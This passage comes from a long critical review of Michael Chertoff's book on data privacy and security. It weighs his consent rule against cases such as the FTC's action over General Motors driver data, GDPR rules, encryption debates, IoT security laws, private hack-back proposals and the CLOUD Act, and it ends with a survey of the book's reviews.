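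In London, Chertoff said that permission must be a definite yes, and that silence after an email with 70 pages of text would not count. When Mendoza objected that a company can't ask a billion people, he replied that companies in that business would have to build a way to ask, and that those with the most data are also the best connected to their users. He accepted that requiring permission could make the data less valuable.

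However, even clear consent can be forced. Suppose an insurer has four equal groups of drivers, whose claims cost it $600, $800, $1,000 and $1,200 a year per driver. It charges everyone the average, $900, then offers to monitor anyone who agrees and charge them what they really cost. The two cheapest groups accept to save money. The remaining drivers cost $1,100 on average, so the insurer raises their price to that, and the $1,000 group accepts too. Anyone who still refuses pays $1,200, so a driver in the safest group who dislikes being watched has to pay an extra $600 a year to avoid it.

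These figures are invented, and many drivers decline monitoring. But the law professor Scott Peppet described the mechanism in 2011 as the "unraveling" of privacy, and it resembles the way chips and scanners spread in James's world. Chertoff's rule permits the insurance scheme he uses to explain the danger, because everyone in the example has given affirmative permission and the monitoring is intrinsic to the policy they bought.

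Chertoff has a partial answer for dominant companies. In CBS News' *Michael Chertoff on why it's too late*, he said people should be able to refuse without losing access to platforms that are almost monopolies. In London he suggested that such platforms could let users pay in cash instead of data.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, put that idea into practice in Europe in November 2023, when it began asking users to accept tracking for advertising or pay at least €9.99 a month. The European Commission fined it €200 million in April 2025 under the EU's competition rules for the largest platforms, because Meta had not offered an equivalent service that used less personal data. Chertoff had called a monthly fee fair, so the Commission was stricter than he was. I count that in the Commission's favour, since a fee protects only people who can afford it.

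### What happened to General Motors drivers

A real case came close to Chertoff's example. In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, alleged that General Motors (GM) had sold data from millions of vehicles without drivers' proper consent. GM's OnStar service, which offers emergency help and directions, recorded some drivers' locations every three seconds. At that rate, it would take about five minutes to collect as many positions as the phone company in *Carpenter* logged in a day. GM also sold records of hard braking, speeding and late-night driving to consumer reporting agencies, whose reports insurers used to set prices or refuse cover. One customer complained to GM, "I pay you, now you're making me pay more to my insurance company."

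Many of these drivers couldn't police their own driving because they didn't know anyone was scoring it. Chertoff's rule would have forbidden the sales, because insurance reports aren't necessary for calling an ambulance.

The FTC made its order final in January 2026. It bars GM from giving the data to consumer reporting agencies for five years and requires express consent for most collection, use and sharing for 20 years. In letters to people who commented on the case, the FTC (2026) noted that drivers can still send their data directly to insurers in return for discounts. Like the order, Chertoff's rule would stop the secret sale of drivers' data but still let drivers knowingly trade it for discounts.

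California went further, announcing a $12.75 million settlement with GM in May, subject to court approval (California Attorney General, *When It Comes to Data Privacy*, 2026). GM had reportedly earned about $20 million nationwide from the sales. The state relied partly on data minimisation, the principle that a company should collect and keep only the data it needs for its stated purpose. DLA Piper's *California's GM Settlement* (2026) calls this one of the most often stated and least enforced principles in privacy law.

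The investigation also found that the sales had not raised Californians' premiums, probably because state law bars insurers from using driving data to set rates, which protects even drivers who are unaware of the risk.

### Stewart Baker's objections

That result supports Stewart Baker, the host of The Cyberlaw Podcast, who worked at the NSA and then under Chertoff at Homeland Security. Baker distrusted a general right to control data and preferred to ban particular abuses as people discover them, as legislators did with revenge pornography. The GM case also shows the drawback of waiting for abuses to be discovered. The company sold Californians' data from 2020 to 2024, and investigators took up the insurance question only after the *New York Times* had reported on the trade. By then, drivers in places without a specific ban had already been harmed.

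Baker also argued that limits on sharing data protect the companies that already hold the most, because newcomers cannot buy it. Chertoff replied that a large company would also need permission to reuse its own data for a new purpose, because the purpose matters more than who pursues it. That answer is good in principle, but a company with a billion users can ask for permission far more easily than one with none. After the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018, Garrett Johnson and colleagues found that websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers and that the market became about 17% more concentrated. An insurers' trade association similarly objected that the GM order would burden smaller insurers.

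Baker next objected that other people have a right to say what they know about you. He mentioned Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that obtained Facebook data through a personality quiz app. About 270,000 people installed the app, which exposed up to 87 million profiles, mostly those of their friends. Chertoff answered that friends' remarks are harmless while they stay scattered among millions of others, and that the law should control the company that gathers them all. This approach protects ordinary conversation, but American courts may still treat the company's use of data as speech. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the sale and use of doctors' prescribing records for marketing.

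Finally, Baker compared a broad right to control data with French parking rules. He said everyone is always in violation of those rules and officials choose whom to punish. Chertoff said only that the United States would not copy certain European methods, then moved on to car insurance. He never explained who would enforce the right he proposed or how they would choose their cases.

### The girl on the flour poster

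Abigail Roberson, a teenager from Rochester, New York, found that a flour company had used her portrait without her consent in an advertisement, of which about 25,000 copies were in circulation. In *Roberson v. Rochester Folding Box Company* (1902), New York's highest court rejected her claim by four votes to three, holding that the law recognised no right to privacy. The state legislature responded in 1903 by banning the use of a person's name or picture for advertising or trade without written consent.

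At the University of Chicago in 2016, Chertoff wrongly said that the court had recognised a right in one's image. On the podcast two years later, he said that courts had at first refused to recognise the right but eventually did. That is true of some states, beginning with Georgia in 1905, but in New York legislators made the change.

Baker said the story was at the heart of Louis Brandeis's article on the right to privacy, but Brandeis and Samuel Warren published it in 1890, twelve years before the ruling. They did complain about photographs taken without permission. Baker is more convincing when he argues that people grew used to cameras, so a broad objection to being photographed shrank into a right against commercial exploitation.

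The 1903 law left photographers free to take pictures and required consent only for particular uses, as Chertoff would do with data. But it worked because it named those uses, which is the approach Baker would prefer.

### Personalised prices

Retailers can use the same kind of inference to set prices. In January 2025 FTC staff reported that they could draw on details as small as mouse movements and the items people leave in an online basket. There was less evidence of actual harm. The Record noted that the agency's example of a new parent seeing higher prices for baby products was hypothetical. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner, dissented from the early release because the study had not yet established definite effects on prices.

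By August 2026 Ferguson himself was announcing a proposal on personalised pricing. He said shoppers expect a listed price to be the one everybody sees (ConsumerAffairs, *FTC warns retailers to disclose when personal data shapes the prices*, 2026). The proposal would warn companies that hiding the use of personal data to set prices could break the law (Hong, *FTC moves to make retailers disclose use of ‘personalized pricing’*, 2026). The duty to disclose would apply only in certain situations (MediaPost, *FTC Proposes 'Personalized Pricing' Disclosures*, 2026). The FTC said it had no power to ban personalised pricing outright (TechSpot, *The FTC is cracking down on companies*, 2026).

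Requiring disclosure protects people less than requiring their permission, as Chertoff wants. Adam Chilton, responding to him in Chicago, said that mandatory disclosure had largely failed because companies overwhelm people with documents nobody can read. A short notice beside a price would be easier to understand, but shoppers still wouldn't know what anyone else paid. The Center for American Progress's *5 Ways the FTC Can Protect Americans From AI-Fueled Surveillance Pricing* (2026) argues for limits on harmful uses of data as well.

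### American and European law

The FTC has to work this way because it relies on a general power over unfair and deceptive practices. By the start of 2026, Congress had passed privacy laws for particular fields, such as credit reports and medical records, but no general privacy law. Around twenty states had general privacy laws in force. Most of these laws let people opt out of the sale of ordinary personal data, whereas Chertoff would make companies ask first. Maryland is stricter and bans the sale of sensitive data altogether. Californians can now use a single online request to tell more than 575 registered data brokers to delete their information.

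The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018, less than two months before the book came out. Chertoff said on the podcast that, details aside, the Europeans "have a point" about control. Two of the regulation's rules resemble his. It limits the reuse of data for new purposes, and it usually requires a company that obtains someone's data from another source to tell that person within a month.

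But the GDPR also restricts collection. A company needs a legal basis before it gathers personal data, and it may collect only what its purpose requires. Consent is one of six legal bases, so a European company can sometimes collect data without the permission Chertoff would demand.

European law also gives people ways to challenge a score. The GDPR restricts decisions made entirely by software when they seriously affect someone, and people can often demand that a human review the result. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice applied this to a German credit agency, ruling that producing a score can count as such a decision if a lender relies on it heavily. In 2025 the court ruled that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how a company used their data to reach the result. The European Commission proposed loosening parts of the GDPR in November 2025, including its rules on automated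 decisions.

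## Network security proposals and the reviews

Chertoff's proposed right of control over data depends on protecting the networks that hold it, which is the book's other subject. On The Cyberlaw Podcast, he called privacy "an empty promise without security". Even if a company promises to use its customers' data only in ways they have agreed to, a thief can copy the data and use it without their consent.

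Baker saw a conflict here, because a company that defends its network has to inspect everything that crosses it, including personal messages. Chertoff would allow the inspection, since a company that has lost control of its network can't keep any promise about what is on it. His rule about purposes should also apply, so an employer who finds an employee's job application while looking for intruders can't hold it against them.

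Theft is a bigger problem for his plan to let the government collect data widely but restrict searches. In 2015 the US government's personnel office disclosed that hackers had taken background-check records on 21.5 million people. Search rules bind an agency's own analysts, but not a foreign spy who has copied the database. Landau (2015), in *A Public Split*, listed among the lessons of the previous 16 years that data is more secure if nobody saves it, which is a good reason to limit collection.

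### Encryption without a government key

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read it. If only the sender and the recipient have keys, the company that carries a message can't give police a readable copy, even if the police have a warrant. FBI directors have called this problem "going dark" and asked companies to keep a way to read the messages. Chertoff opposed that request at a security conference in Aspen in July 2015.

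At the University of Chicago Law School, Chertoff said that limiting encryption trades "one kind of security for another kind of security". Police would gain evidence, but criminals and foreign spies could find the same way in. He told Vanian (2016), in *Former Homeland Security Chief Talks Apple, FBI, And Encryption*, that if nobody had locks on their doors, police could serve search warrants more easily, but there would be more burglaries.

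The comparison makes his case look a little stronger than it is. Police with a warrant can break down a locked door but may never be able to read a well-encrypted message. In The Cipher Brief's *Going Dark*, Chertoff answered that criminals have always tried to hide and investigators have still found ways to identify threats. That is less reassuring when the crime is sending images of child abuse, because a company that can't read messages can't easily detect the images. An essay from the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, acknowledged the rise in such offences but called encryption "only one of the challenges".

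Chertoff thought companies had to give investigators some help. In 1977 the Supreme Court had required a telephone company to help investigators record the numbers a suspect dialled. But he objected when the FBI wanted Apple to write new software to get into an iPhone used by one of the attackers who killed 14 people in San Bernardino in 2015. The FBI found another way into the phone and dropped its request, so no higher court decided how far the duty to help goes.

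He also told the Chicago audience that a company able to read its customers' data can't refuse a lawful government request for it. An email provider that scans messages to sell advertising would have to comply, while one that holds no key would have nothing readable to give. US law has treated phone carriers in much the same way since 1994. They must make wiretaps possible, but they don't have to decrypt a customer's messages unless they supplied the encryption and have the key.

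Later events support his warning about built-in access. In 2024 American officials disclosed that hackers linked to China had broken into several phone companies and reached systems used for court-ordered wiretaps. That December, federal officials advised people to use encrypted messaging. Congress has considered bills to require access to encrypted data but has not passed one. The British government, by contrast, reportedly ordered Apple in early 2025 to provide access to customers' encrypted backups, and Apple withdrew its strongest backup protection from Britain.

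### Who pays for an insecure camera

Chertoff wants manufacturers to take some responsibility for the security of connected devices. He warned Fitch that a smart refrigerator could let an intruder into a home network. Criminals can also hijack thousands of devices and use them together to attack somebody else.

The market produces too little security when insecure devices mostly harm people other than their owners. Suppose a more secure camera costs $3 extra to make, and an insecure one causes an average of $1 of harm to its owner and $10 to everyone else. A buyer who considers only their own losses will choose the insecure camera, although the secure one would leave society $8 better off.

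In September 2018, the podcast's panel discussed a California bill on device security. Paul Rosenzweig, a former Homeland Security official, doubted that it would make anyone much safer. Chertoff disagreed. He thought the bill was incomplete but valuable because it placed some of the responsibility on the manufacturer. California enacted it that month, and since 2020 the law has required devices sold there to have reasonable security features, such as a unique password for each device. Only public authorities can enforce it. Baker predicted that ten more states would copy the law within a year, but only Oregon did.

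Europe has gone further. Britain banned easily guessed default passwords in 2024. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to deal with security flaws throughout a product's support period, with most duties applying from December 2027. The act also covers importers, which partly answers the law professor Gus Hurwitz's objection on the podcast that California could hardly sue thousands of cheap manufacturers in China.

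### "Deputize", not "delegate"

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law, forbids access without authorisation, whatever the motive, so a company that traces its stolen files to a stranger's server may not search that server for them. Chertoff proposes "licensing private sectors to defend their networks", in a passage quoted by The Washington Times (2018).

Chertoff would let companies investigate beyond their own networks only with the government's authority and under its direction. He does not propose a general right to retaliate. In Chicago he asked who would pay if a company disabled a server and a hospital went dark, and on the podcast he added that a private company could escalate a conflict. He summed up his position as "deputize. Don't delegate", meaning that companies should act under supervision rather than decide for themselves how to use the authority they receive.

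Chertoff argues for deputizing private companies because the government needs more capacity and they already have the skills. But an agency without enough people to investigate may not have enough to supervise deputies either. Supervision also creates a diplomatic problem. Under international law, a state is generally responsible for what private people do on its instructions, so the United States would be responsible for a deputy's mistake on a foreign server.

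In a review on the advance-copy site NetGalley, the book blogger David Wineberg objected that Chertoff was reviving privateers, the private ships that governments once licensed to seize enemy vessels. *Cybersecurity and the Age of Privateering* makes the same comparison in describing the debate over such licences for companies. The comparison fits delegation better than it fits Chertoff's proposal, since a privateer captain chose his own targets and a court reviewed the capture afterwards. Wineberg's point about motive is harder to dismiss, because privateers worked for plunder and a security firm that earns money from each pursuit would have a reason to pursue more.

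Bills introduced in Congress in 2017 and 2019 would have let hacking victims go outside their own networks to identify attackers, but neither passed. A House bill introduced in August 2025 would revive actual letters of marque, the licences once given to privateers, for use against cybercriminals. Microsoft already does something close to supervised defence when it asks a judge for permission to seize the internet addresses that criminals use to control hijacked computers.

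### Data in one country, police in another

In December 2013 a US magistrate judge approved a warrant for emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin, and the company argued that the warrant could not apply to data held in Ireland. While the case was pending, Chertoff told his Chicago audience that whether it could depended on whose information it was. He said that billing records belong to the company, but a customer's emails may be more like the contents of a safe deposit box. He also asked how Americans would react if North Korea demanded data about its critics in the United States.

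An appeals court ruled for Microsoft in 2016. The case was before the Supreme Court when Congress passed the CLOUD Act in March 2018, and the justices then dismissed the case as moot. The act requires providers under US jurisdiction to produce data they control, wherever they store it. It also allows agreements under which approved foreign governments can send orders directly to American companies. Agreements with Britain and Australia are in force.

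Chertoff and Rosenzweig had suggested in a 2015 paper that countries agree on whose law applies. It could be the law that governs the person who created the data, the person it describes, the place where the harm occurred, or the company holding the data. Congress chose a rule close to the last of these. North Korea would never qualify under the approval process, but that process can't protect a company's employees in a country that ignores it. Chertoff reminded Vanian that Brazil had arrested a Facebook executive in a dispute over data.

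Chertoff's worst case was that every country would require its citizens' data to be stored within its borders, leaving "many inter-nets" in place of one. The CLOUD Act may have added to the pressure for such rules. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told French senators under oath that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to the American authorities without France's consent. Storing data in France doesn't remove that risk if an American company controls the data, so some European governments now want European suppliers.

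### Responding to a cyber attack

Chertoff wants "a clear doctrine about how to effectively deter or respond to a cyberattack", as The Washington Times quotes him. A government has to identify an attacker before it can punish them, and he points out that hackers "do not wear uniforms".

On the podcast, Chertoff defended criminal charges against foreign hackers who will probably never stand trial. A detailed indictment gives the public evidence to discuss, whereas intelligence agencies often offer only vague statements. When the Justice Department charged Chinese military officers with stealing trade secrets, it also warned companies that might profit from the theft. He considers sanctions useful too, though governments can overuse them.

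These are ways to punish attackers. The doctrine Chertoff asked for would also tell them beforehand what would provoke a response. That might prevent a miscalculation, but it would show them how much they could do without serious consequences. Since 2018 the US military has had a public policy of disrupting hostile hackers before they reach American networks, but the government has still not published a firm threshold for retaliation.

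### Short reviews, mostly favourable

Publishers Weekly reviewed the book in May 2018, two months before publication. Its reviewer offered no criticism, called the book a "useful overview" with sensible recommendations, and described it as both a primer on big data and a road map for legislators.

Kirkus Reviews (2018) was slightly less favorable. Its reviewer thought Chertoff had deep experience and raised dangers many readers would not have considered, such as insurers monitoring what people buy and eat, but wrote that the prose "rarely rises above workmanlike".

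Joshua Sinai, an analyst at a security consultancy, reviewed the book for The Washington Times the day before it came out. He called it "important and insightful" and an "authoritative guide", but most of his article is summary. He also blurs the book's central idea by writing about the "autonomy" of personal data, when Chertoff is concerned with the autonomy of people.

*Library Journal* gave the book a starred review, and the extract on the publisher's page highlights its support for encryption without government access. *Booklist* called it "serious but accessible" and noted that it combines wider government data collection with tighter rules on searching. Neither extract contains any criticism, but publishers choose extracts to sell books. The publisher also quotes Kirkus on the depth of Chertoff's experience but omits the first half of the sentence, which contains the remark about his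 prose.

Ordinary readers were less impressed, and the book averages about 3.6 out of 5 from 146 ratings on Goodreads. Wineberg found "nothing new" in it and no insight from Chertoff's years in government, and called it a "facile disappointment". Two other readers praised the legal history but complained about a long explanation of how networks carry data. One of them thought the book documented the problems well but offered few strategies for solving them. That complaint is too harsh on the privacy chapters, since Chertoff proposes a definite rule for companies, but fairer on deterrence.

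### Friends, colleagues and clients

The publisher's page also carries eight endorsements, all from people who had served in government or Congress. Jeh Johnson, a later Secretary of Homeland Security, calls Chertoff "my friend and predecessor". John Scarlett, a former head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, mentions that he worked with Chertoff. Michael Hayden, who had run the NSA and the CIA, praises the book without mentioning a business connection. The Cyberlaw Podcast's *Interview with General Michael Hayden*, released the same month as the book, introduces him as a principal at the Chertoff Group.

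Baker called Chertoff "my former boss" in his notice for the podcast episode, and Rosenzweig had also worked under Chertoff. Baker praised the book warmly, but his objections to a right to control data went deeper than any in the published reviews. He also thought Chertoff had become more cautious about government access to data. Chertoff himself said his proposals would be "pretty familiar and comfortable to government security agencies".

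Publishers Weekly similarly described the man who helped write the Patriot Act as a "previous" proponent of government surveillance. The word wrongly suggests that Chertoff had stopped supporting it, since he was still defending the phone-records programme in 2018. Three years earlier, Motherboard's *The Man Who Crafted the Patriot Act Now Supports Your Right to Encrypt Data* more accurately said he had "not quite" become a privacy advocate, because he had changed his mind about encryption but still supported the NSA's mass surveillance.

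Kirkus mentioned Chertoff's consulting firm but did not ask whether it influenced his views. The national security blog emptywheel raised that question in *Michael Chertoff Makes the Case against Back Doors* (2015). It noted that he worked with technology companies on encryption and might be voicing their opinions for pay, but it gave weight to the argument because it came from a career prosecutor. Many experts with no stake in his firm also oppose government access to encrypted data, so the argument doesn't depend on his motives. His support for licensed private defenders deserved closer scrutiny, because such rules would create work for security consultants.

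### Claims the reviewers did not test

The reception of *Exploding Data* was favourable but shallow, and long reviews in law, intelligence or privacy journals are hard to find. Similar books did get such reviews. In *A Review of "The Future of Foreign Intelligence"*, Brenner (2018) agreed with Laura Donohue that current law no longer protects people's rights, while calling her attack on the surveillance laws a "full-throated denunciation". A homeland security journal had reviewed Chertoff's 2009 book alongside his predecessor Tom Ridge's in *Same Priorities, Different Perspectives*.

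Chertoff's proposals for government depend on officials obeying search rules, but none of the professional reviewers asked whether they would. Reviewers could have checked Judge Walton's findings about the NSA's alert list and the oversight board's verdict on the phone records, which had been public for more than four years. *Library Journal*'s extract praises his support for encryption everywhere, then describes the loss of privacy as secondary without noting that encryption protects privacy.

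Sinai reported, with apparent approval, that Chertoff wants internet service providers to ensure that extremist and "fake news" websites are "carefully monitored and controlled". Sinai did not ask who would decide what counts as fake, or how that power fits with a book about free choice. Chertoff described a narrower task in New America's *Hacking, Privacy, and Democratic Freedoms in the Information Age* (2019). He wanted social media companies to close accounts run by Russians posing as Americans and to stop automated accounts from making posts look more popular than they are, while leaving people free to express opinions that others think are wrong.
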